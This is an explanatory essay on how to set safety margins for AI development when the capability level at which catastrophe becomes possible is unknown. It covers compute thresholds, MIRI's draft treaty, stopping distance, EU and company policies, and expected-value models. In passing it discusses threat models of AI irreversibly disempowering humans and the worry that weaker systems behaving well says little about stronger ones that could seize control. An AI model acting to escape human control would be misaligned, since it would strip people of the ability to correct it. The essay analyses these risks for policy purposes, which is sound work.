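# Safety margins for AI development when the location of a catastrophic threshold is unknown

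## A dangerous threshold that nobody can locate

A safety margin for AI development is the gap that developers or governments leave between the most capable AI they allow and the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes possible. A bridge designer who knows the load at which a steel beam fails can set a similar margin by choosing a beam several times stronger than the traffic requires. AI developers have no equivalent figure. Nobody has measured how capable a system must be before it could do humanity irreversible harm, and the only complete test would be to build such a system.

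The frontier, the most capable level of AI reached so far, advances as companies train models with more computation and better methods. Many of these companies openly aim at superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. Some researchers want development to stop well before that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival.

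### The driver in the fog

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for stopping early with the analogy of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is. MIRI writes that "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes". Any stretch of road could end at the cliff, and a driver who stops too soon loses far less than one who stops too late. MIRI therefore proposes limits on training well below today's frontier, although it does not think today's systems are dangerous in the relevant sense.

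The image is older than the AI debate. John Holdren, an environmental scientist at Harvard, used it for climate change in a speech covered in Harvard's *Holdren talks back to skeptics of global warming* (2007). He said nobody heading for a cliff would listen to a passenger who objected that it was foggy and the cliff's position was uncertain. In the version that opens *Global Warning*, a 2008 profile of Holdren in the Kennedy School Bulletin, the car also has bad brakes. Warming would continue for some time even if greenhouse gas concentrations stopped rising, so the driver has to brake before reaching the last safe point. Earth scientists who propose planetary boundaries face a similar problem.

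Unlike AI development, MIRI's car has no particular reason to go forward. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio includes a reason in *Introducing LawZero*, where a family drives up a foggy mountain road without guardrails towards an incredible prize at the top. *Prudential policies to address fundamental uncertainty about environmental tipping points*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes a walker on a windy hill at dusk who wants the best view, which may be right beside a cliff that the walker can no longer see. The sensible walker backs away and accepts a worse view, but it is hard to decide how far to back away, and "brake" does not answer that question. MIRI acknowledges the difficulty, conceding that a limit set too low would forgo a huge amount of value.

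### What the argument assumes

The driver is right to brake if there is a cliff at an unknown distance, a car that goes over it is lost for good, and the car can stop somewhere safe. People who like this analogy do not all accept the same version of these premises.

MIRI and Bengio differ most about whether the cliff exists. The driver in MIRI's analogy *knows* it is there, and MIRI's *The Problem* gives its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI, if it comes this decade, will bring an unprecedented catastrophe. Bengio told a Montreal conference that "there might be a precipice behind that fog" and that the scientific evidence does not settle the matter, as Lowey (2024) reported in *AI development is like speeding in a car*. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives a general reason to expect danger at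 some point. It argues that every drug is toxic at some dose, and that it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is plausible, but it is not enough to support MIRI's view, because a system could help terrorists and still leave humanity able to recover.

The threshold may also not be a single, fixed level of intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists conditions that must all hold for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system, sufficient knowledge, rapid conversion of intelligence and knowledge into decisive control, and use of that control for catastrophic ends. On this account, the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible depends on how much knowledge and control the system has or can quickly acquire. Policies other than slowing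 development can therefore move the threshold, even though its location remains unknown.

Unlike most other dangers that AI poses, this one is irreversible. Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment, war, engineered pathogens and police-state surveillance, and judge that humanity could probably survive them. The halt they propose is chiefly meant to address AI that becomes able to disempower humans permanently. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, likewise defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. If developers could recover from a mistake, they could advance, observe the damage and retreat, and would soon learn where the threshold is. MIRI's announcement of its proposed agreement describes a likely "point of no return", after which people no longer have the power to correct a failure.

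Researchers cannot simply calculate where that point is. Regularities known as scaling laws let them forecast from small training runs how well a larger model will predict text, but that score does not show what the model will be able to do. MIRI points out that the forecasts also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving rapidly. Developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. AI development may also be accelerating. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), reports that at Anthropic, a leading AI company, the share of research and development tasks that AI finished with humans only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The figures appeared in coverage of a joint warning by 22 researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI capable of developing better AI could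 compress years of progress into months.

Some alignment researchers expect the threshold to become easier to locate as developers get closer to it. If AI systems fail in visible and steadily larger ways along the way, developers can learn from these warnings. Pessimists answer that a system with no chance of seizing control is in a different position from one that would succeed, so good behaviour from the weaker system is poor evidence about the stronger one.

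Whether there is a safe place to stop receives the least attention. The economist Tyler Cowen directly disputes that there is one in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway and that international cooperation is not a realistic option, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. Scher and colleagues accept part of the practical point. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is why they want a global agreement. Cowen's argument shows that stopping may be risky or short-lived, but it does not show that continuing is less risky, which is the comparison needed to make a decision.

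Gan's model separates *step hazard*, the danger of advancing to a stronger system, from *state hazard*, the danger of having a system of a given strength in use. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard keeps accumulating, so a stopping point is fully safe only if its state hazard is zero.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen's essay also became the standard example of the opposite error from panic. Cowen argues that nobody can predict the results of a radical technology, that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", and that "we should take the plunge". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reduces this reasoning to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

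Alexander tests the inference from uncertainty to safety on an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. He then tries three ways to repair the inference. The first appeals to the base rate for major inventions, which have never wiped out humanity. But more intelligent species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests the opposite base rate, and being uncertain doesn't help us choose between the two comparisons. The second counts scenarios and gives extinction a probability of 1% because it is one possibility in a hundred, but that figure depends on how finely one divides the harmless outcomes. The third assigns probability zero to anything unproven, a habit Alexander traces to early assurances that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between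 people.

The criticism is sound, but it does not defeat Cowen's case for going ahead, which also rests on his claim that stasis is not available and on the benefits he expects. Alexander's own default is also questionable. He says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%, but uncertainty alone does not determine a probability. Like the 1%, the 50% depends on how someone words the possibilities. "Harm or no harm" gives harm a probability of one half, while "extinction, lesser harm or no harm" gives extinction one third.

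### Measuring from an unknown point

The cliff in MIRI's image is the *threshold*, the level of AI development beyond which an irreversible catastrophe follows or becomes much more likely. (MIRI itself uses the word for the legal limits it would set well short of the cliff.) A driver who stops in the fog cannot tell whether the cliff is a metre or a kilometre ahead, and if the catastrophe is delayed, development might already have crossed the threshold. The margin therefore cannot be a known distance. A decision-maker can instead state a range of places where the threshold might lie, and the margin is the part of that range that development leaves unused when it stops. The margin can also be expressed as the probability that development has already crossed the threshold at the stopping point, with a wider margin meaning a lower probability. Both measures depend on beliefs as well as on how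 far development has gone, so two people with different beliefs can correctly report different margins for the same stopping point.

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible locations of the threshold, representing beliefs held before further evidence comes in. How far to trust it depends on whether the problem involves risk or ambiguity. Under *risk*, the outcome is open but the probabilities are known, as in a coin toss. Under *ambiguity*, which the CORE Econ textbook calls fundamental uncertainty, the right probabilities are themselves in doubt. The textbook classes tipping points as ambiguous because the societies able to study collapse are the ones that have not been through it.

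AI is a case of ambiguity. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Alexander's estimate was 33%. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Expert views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Even if experts agreed on one of these figures, developers could not derive a safety margin from it, because it would not show the level of capability at which the danger begins.

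*Hazard* is the immediate risk of catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Gan measures it per month. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%, slightly less than 12% because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. For deciding where to stop, the useful measure is hazard per unit of progress. If F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at or before level x, and f(x) is the probability density at x, the hazard is f(x) / (1 − F(x)), where 1 − F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies beyond x.

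### A worked example with ten units

Suppose that AI development now stands at level 0, which is safe and worth 100. Each further unit of development adds 20. A threshold lies somewhere in the next ten units, and crossing it destroys all the value, including the original 100. A developer who stops at level 4 ends up with 180 if the threshold is at 9, still five units away, but with nothing if it was at 3.

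The table gives the probability of having crossed the threshold under three priors. The even prior gives every location equal probability, the early prior gives more to the nearer units, and the late prior gives more to the farther ones.

| Stopping level | Units left unused | Worth if not crossed | Crossed, even prior | Crossed, early prior | Crossed, late prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
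| 2 | 8 | 140 | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 180 | 40% | 64% | 16% |
| 6 | 4 | 220 | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 8 | 2 | 260 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 10 | 0 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At level 4, with six units still unused, the chance of ruin ranges from 16% to 64%, depending on the prior. The hazard is the chance that the next unit contains the threshold, given that all earlier units were safe. Under the even prior, it is one in ten for the first unit and one in five after five safe units. After nine safe units, the threshold is certain to be in the last one because no other unit remains.

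The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything about AI. The example treats it as certain that the threshold exists and that level 0 is safe. Both premises are disputed, and both assumptions favor MIRI's position. The example also leaves out rivals and delayed catastrophes. It assumes that waiting has no downside, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for moving sooner depends on the downsides of waiting.

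There are several rules for choosing a stopping point from such a table. Maximising expected value means choosing the level with the highest probability-weighted average outcome. A limit on ruin sets the largest acceptable probability of crossing the threshold and allows development up to the level where that probability is reached. Under the common form of the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. Ambiguity aversion gives extra weight to the less favourable of the credible priors. Maximin, a more extreme relative, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret means choosing the level whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

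## Choosing a scale on which to measure the margin

In the ten-unit example, everyone can see that development is at level 4, and a developer can decline to go on to level 5. Real AI development has no such units, so anyone who wants a margin must first decide what to measure. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, the abilities the model shows in tests, the estimated risk of harm, and the speed of AI-assisted research.

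A good scale would pass three tests, and none of the candidates passes them all. Developers would be able to read it before taking the step it is meant to prevent, because a reading after an irreversible catastrophe is useless. Outsiders would be able to verify it, since rival companies and governments won't take each other's word. It would also track danger closely enough for a low reading to be reassuring.

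| Scale | Readable before the step? | Can outsiders verify it? | How closely does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Yes, by monitoring chips | Loosely, and less so as methods improve |
| Measured capability | Only once a model or a partly trained version exists | Partly, if the developer gives testers access | More closely, but tests can miss abilities |
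| Estimated risk | In principle, as a forecast | Barely, because estimates rest on judgement | Directly, if the estimates were reliable |
| Speed of AI-driven research | Only as a forecast | Only with access to a company's internal data | It shows how fast danger approaches, not how far away it is |

### Compute or capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An inspector who knows where the chips are can therefore estimate what training is possible.

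Compute is an imperfect scale because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability. With better data and algorithms, each operation adds more ability. Developers also add abilities after the main training run, through further training (called post-training) and by letting a model do more computation while it answers a question.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that regulators use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that companies base the decision to go ahead mainly on capability. Estimated risk would be the best scale in theory, because it measures what society cares about. For instance, a limit might be that a system must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. But risk estimates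 are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

One compromise is for a company to decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the routes by which an ability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high. This makes the reasoning behind the threshold explicit, but someone still has to guess how likely each route is.

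MIRI uses compute to make a decision that Koessler and colleagues say compute is too crude to settle. The two groups have different dangers in mind. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, the developer can finish the model, test it, and keep it secure and unreleased if the results are bad. MIRI worries about a model that nobody can contain once it exists, in which case testing the finished model comes after the dangerous step. Testing partly trained versions would narrow the difference, but only if abilities grow smoothly enough between tests for the developer to anticipate dangerous ones.

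For an irreversible threshold, MIRI's argument is stronger. Capability tests are also biased, because they can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and an artificial test may be a poor guide to behaviour in the world. The problem is growing for frontier models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

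The speed of AI-driven research describes how fast development is moving along the scale rather than where it is. Speed matters because the hazard per month is the hazard per unit of progress multiplied by the units covered that month. In the ten-unit example with the even prior, a developer who advances one unit in the first year runs a 10% chance of ruin, while one who advances two units runs a 20% chance, even though both have the same beliefs about the threshold. Research speed alone can't determine where to stop, but it affects how early a developer has to start slowing down.

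### MIRI's limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree. Inspectors could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval.

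People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, because many can be freely downloaded and nobody could recall them. But the treaty would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, to stop developers from turning an old model into a much stronger one. It would also allow exemptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP.

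These limits are well below what companies already do. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Other models of the time used more. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, according to Scher and colleagues, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty estimates that about 30 had passed 10^25, starting with GPT-4. These counts are approximate because companies often keep the figures for their leading models secret, and they can only have risen since. The ban's threshold would therefore be at most a tenth of the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP, MIRI's example of training on 100,000 chips, would be 100 times the threshold.

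MIRI sets a limit this low mainly because of the uncertainty behind its fog analogy, but it also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there are signs that AI is speeding up work inside those companies. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000, but MIRI gives this little weight. It sets the lower limit of 10^22 high enough that hobbyists won't break it by accident.

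Past treaties have set limits below levels already reached. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. They also argue for a numerical limit over a verbal standard, which would leave the parties to quarrel over its meaning.

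If the models trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 were safe, as MIRI believes, then the threshold for models built with the same methods lies above 10^25 FLOP. The ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP therefore leaves a margin of at least a factor of ten, and possibly far more. Expressing the margin as a probability would require a prior over the compute needed for a catastrophe, which MIRI doesn't offer. MIRI calls the choice of 10^24 a gamble that this much compute, used with the methods available before the treaty, is not enough for superintelligence.

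### How a compute margin erodes

As methods improve, developers can achieve more within a fixed compute limit. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If a model took G times the compute that a limit allows, and the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, developers can match that model within the limit after ln G / ln r years. For the fourfold gap between the ban and DeepSeek-R1, that is ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.3 years.

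The threefold figure is probably too low. MIRI gives no number but says more recent data shows a much faster trend. The right-hand column below assumes that efficiency improves twice as fast. This means a ninefold fall each year rather than a sixfold one, because two years of threefold gains multiply.

| Gap between the limit and an existing model | Time to close at 3× a year | Time to close at 9× a year |
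|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |

MIRI imagined its treaty taking effect one to two years after publication. At the threefold rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of three to nine in that time, so the gap to DeepSeek-R1 could be gone before the ban began. Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would close a fourfold gap at once, perhaps with little warning.

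Once the gap closes, there is no longer any assurance that everything within the limit is weaker than something people have already lived with. This doesn't mean that catastrophe arrives at that point, since the gap is measured to a model that MIRI considers safe.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so deserves stricter oversight, if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules warn that hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years, although they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. Regulators who want to cover only the most advanced models therefore have to keep raising the threshold. MIRI's treaty aims to hold capability down, which requires lowering the threshold over time.

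The treaty is meant to slow the erosion by restricting research as well as training. It would control or prohibit work on methods that bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required. It would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many sites. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Without these restrictions, inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips. After about four years at the threefold rate, an unmonitored run just below 10^22 FLOP would match what 10^24 achieves today.

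To detect forbidden research, inspectors would allow monitored training runs to use only approved techniques, so a new technique in one of these runs would show that somebody had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues also rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and argue that the task is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is still the weakest part of the plan, because a better algorithm can start as one researcher's idea, which is harder to detect than the chips needed for a large training run.

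A limit on compute might by itself slow the improvement of algorithms. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that much of this improvement depends on scale, because some new algorithms emerge only when developers train larger models. Capping the size of training runs would then prevent some of the improvement. Davidson adds that METR's recent claim to see no bottlenecks ahead is evidence against such a dependence. It would be unwise to count this slowdown as part of the margin.

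### Stopping distance

A car travels some way between the moment a hazard comes into view and the moment the wheels stop. AI development has a stopping distance too, and a margin narrower than that distance gives no protection. The distance depends on how far the true level may lie above the measured one, how long it takes to notice that development has reached the chosen limit, and how long it then takes to halt:

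stopping distance = measurement error + speed × (detection delay + reaction time)

Suppose that development in the ten-unit example advances two units a year, that tests may understate the true level by one unit, and that noticing and halting take six months each. The stopping distance is 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3 units. A developer who wants to stop no later than level 4 must order the halt when the tests read level 1. Waiting for a reading of 4 may take the developer to level 7, which raises the chance of having crossed the threshold from the intended 40% to 70% under the even prior. If progress doubles to four units a year, the stopping distance grows to five units, and even ordering a halt at a reading of 0 may be too late to stop by level 4.

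In its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That range is wide for a quantity that a company might use to decide when to slow down. METR had far better access than an ordinary outsider would, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

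METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. If the two judgements concern the same threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise the crossing. A compute margin shrinks in that time by a factor of about 1.4 at the threefold rate and by 2 at the ninefold rate. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the delay probably did no harm, but a similar delay near the catastrophic threshold could be fatal.

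Reaction time depends on what has to stop. In an emergency, the head of the draft treaty's technical body could tighten the compute limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval, but countries would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and gather them into monitored sites. Reacting also becomes harder once a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control the running of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures.

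### Margins in the EU Code and company policies

The EU's rules for advanced AI explicitly include a safety margin. Companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter Bengio helped draft as a chair (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The company may continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a margin, and it must also act if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable.

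The Code requires the margin to account for several uncertainties, most of which correspond to parts of the stopping distance. Tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities cause measurement error, and capability gains after the assessment correspond to the distance development covers during a delay. The Code also requires the margin to account for the possibility that somebody circumvents or disables the safeguards, which the formula leaves out. A company that relies on safeguards to make a strong model acceptable needs extra room in case they fail.

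The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify how wide it should be. The company itself defines the tiers, chooses the margin and makes the first judgement about whether the model is acceptable. It must also explain its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, and estimate when its models will move past the highest tier they have reached so far. Regulators can challenge these explanations and estimates, but two companies with similar models could still follow the same wording and choose very different margins.

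Company policies mostly use the capability scale too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of these policies describe dangerous levels of capability, and the companies check their test results against them. A sample policy that METR wrote for developers calls for "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" but doesn't suggest a size.

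Unusually, Anthropic also has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the threshold as met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined factor of nine, a year at double speed must bring a factor of 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

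The word "expect" works as a buffer because it lets Anthropic act on a forecast without waiting for slow measurements to confirm it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the word this way in its stock market filing of 10 November 2026, where it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had published a document saying that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

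Outsiders could reach a different view of the timing from the same policy. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the line, while the company was saying only that it might do so imminently. A few days hardly matter here, but the disagreement shows a drawback of basing a threshold on expectations. Such a threshold can give an earlier warning than any measurement, but nobody outside the company can check what the company expects.

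An early warning also has to make the developer slow down, or it does not protect the margin. When Anthropic's threshold is met, its policy calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of internal AI work and published risk reports, but does not require a halt. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had already dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter requirements. These would give more warning on a scale this hard to read, but the company would still have to decide in advance at which threshold it would stop.

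## Calculating a margin from expected value

Given a scale, a prior and an estimate of the value of further AI progress, a developer can calculate which stopping point has the highest expected value (the probability-weighted average outcome). This calculation also determines the margin.

### The stopping rule

Let v(x) be what the world is worth if development stops safely at level x. As before, F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at or before x. If crossing the threshold destroys everything of value, the expected value of stopping at x is

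v(x) × (1 − F(x))

Going slightly further has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is v′(x), the extra value per unit of progress, which people receive only if the threshold is still ahead. The probability of that is 1 − F(x). The cost is the loss of everything achieved so far, v(x), if the threshold lies in the next stretch, and the probability of that is F′(x) per unit. Progress is therefore worth the risk while v′(x) × (1 − F(x)) is greater than v(x) × F′(x). Dividing both sides by v(x) × (1 − F(x)) gives the rule:

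v′(x) / v(x) > F′(x) / (1 − F(x))

The left side is the proportional gain from another unit of progress, and the right side is the hazard. A developer who maximises expected value continues only while the next small step would increase the world's value by a larger percentage than the step's percentage chance of ending in catastrophe.

In the ten-unit example, level x is worth 100 + 20x, so the proportional gain per unit is 20 / (100 + 20x), or 1 / (5 + x). Under the even prior, the hazard is 1 / (10 − x). At level 0 the gain is 20% per unit and the hazard is 10%, so advancing raises the expected value. The gain then falls and the hazard rises until they are equal at level 2.5. Stopping there gives a 75% chance of a world worth 150 and a 25% chance of nothing, for an expected value of 112.5, compared with a certain 100 at level 0. The margin is 7.5 unused units, or a 25% probability of having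 crossed the threshold.

Few people would call that a safety margin, because the developer takes a one-in-four chance of destroying everything for an average improvement of 12.5%. Small changes to the assumptions also move the stopping point a long way.

| Change to the example | Best stopping level | Chance of having crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (even prior) | 2.5 | 25% |
| Early prior | 0 | 0% |
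| Late prior | 4.3 | 19% |
| Present level worth 200 instead of 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Catastrophe worth −100 instead of 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Value counted by its square root | 0 | 0% |
| Only a 50% chance that there is a threshold in the ten units | 7.5 | 37.5% |

Doubt about whether the threshold exists can perversely lead a developer to accept a greater risk of catastrophe. If p is the probability that there is a threshold within the ten units, the best stopping level is 5/p − 2.5, up to a maximum of ten. A developer who is certain of the threshold stops at 2.5 and runs a 25% risk. One who gives it a 50% chance stops at 7.5 and runs a 37.5% risk, and one who gives it a 40% chance goes to level 10 and runs a 40% risk. Safety research that halved the risk at every level would have the same effect as halving p. Each level would be safer, but a developer who was certain of the threshold and followed the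 rule would advance to 7.5 instead of 2.5, raising the overall risk from 25% to 37.5%. The research would still be worth having by this standard, because the expected value would rise from 112.5 to about 156.

The rule finds a single stopping point only if the hazard does not fall too quickly as development advances. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) assumes that the hazard does not fall in its economic model of unknown thresholds. If a developer believed that most of the danger lay in the next unit and that progress beyond it was mostly safe, the first small step could lower expected value even though going the whole way would raise it. The developer would then have to compare the expected values of all the levels.

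### Why larger stakes don't widen the margin

Under expected value, the size of the stakes does not by itself change where development stops. If every outcome in the ten-unit example is worth a billion times as much, v′ and v both grow by a factor of a billion, their ratio stays the same, and development still stops at 2.5. People who want to stop early often point out how much is at stake, including the lives of everyone who might be born in future, but future generations would also enjoy the benefits of successful AI.

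The right margin depends on the size of the further gain relative to what is already at risk. Suppose the present world is worth 200, because it contains something valuable that AI can't improve, and each unit of progress still adds 20. The first unit then offers a gain of only 10%, which is no more than the hazard, so the developer should stay at level 0. An appeal to future generations therefore supports a wider margin only if they would lose proportionally more from a catastrophe than they would gain from further progress.

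The best stopping level also depends on the value assigned to the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié write the expected loss from advancing as the hazard multiplied by the damage, which is the difference between what people have if development stops and what they have after the catastrophe. When the catastrophe is worth 0, the damage is v(x). A catastrophe that left people in permanent misery might be worse than one that left nobody. If it is worth −100, the damage at level 0 is 200, and the expected loss from the next unit is 10% of that, or 20. This already equals the gain, and both the hazard and the damage increase with each advance, so advancing is never worthwhile. If instead the survivors kept half of the value at level 0, the best stopping level would rise to 3.75.

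The zero point on the value scale has to stand for something specific. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome, including the catastrophe, changes nothing, but raising or lowering the catastrophe's value alone can switch the answer between "advance" and "stop". Economists who apply the expected-value rule usually set extinction at zero, then use people's choices about risk to estimate how far above zero life is today.

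### Risk aversion

So far, the example has treated wealth of 150 as 50% better than wealth of 100. Many people would value the increase less, because extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty. Economists express this with a utility function, which converts wealth into how much people value having it. When utility rises more slowly than wealth, people are risk-averse, meaning they turn down some gambles that would make them richer on average.

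With square-root utility, the present level is worth 10 and level 2.5 is worth about 12.2. A 75% chance of 12.2 has an expected value of about 9.2, which is less than 10, so the gamble is no longer worth taking. No smaller step is worth taking either, because the square root halves the proportional gain at every level. At level 0, the gain falls from 20% to 10%, which equals the hazard.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used the same kind of rule to weigh economic growth against human extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

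value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk

A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the left side, the ratio of the two, is about 6. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10. Society should therefore continue until growing wealth has raised the value of a year of life from 6 to 10 times annual consumption.

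How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones measures with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma). At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk worth running | Largest one-time risk worth running for infinite consumption |
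|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 2.6% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to one in twenty-five, even though beliefs about the danger stay the same. The last column comes from a second version of the model, in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich if it does not kill them. Utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, an average American today has a utility of 6 out of a maximum of 7, according to Jones's figures. Infinite wealth could then add only one seventh of the maximum, so a risk above one in seven could never be worth taking. The acceptable risk is half of that, about 7%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people much of the way to the ceiling without AI.

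The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of Jones's rule falls to 5, which is below the present value of life, so society should stop immediately at any of these values of γ. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has measurements precise enough to distinguish them.

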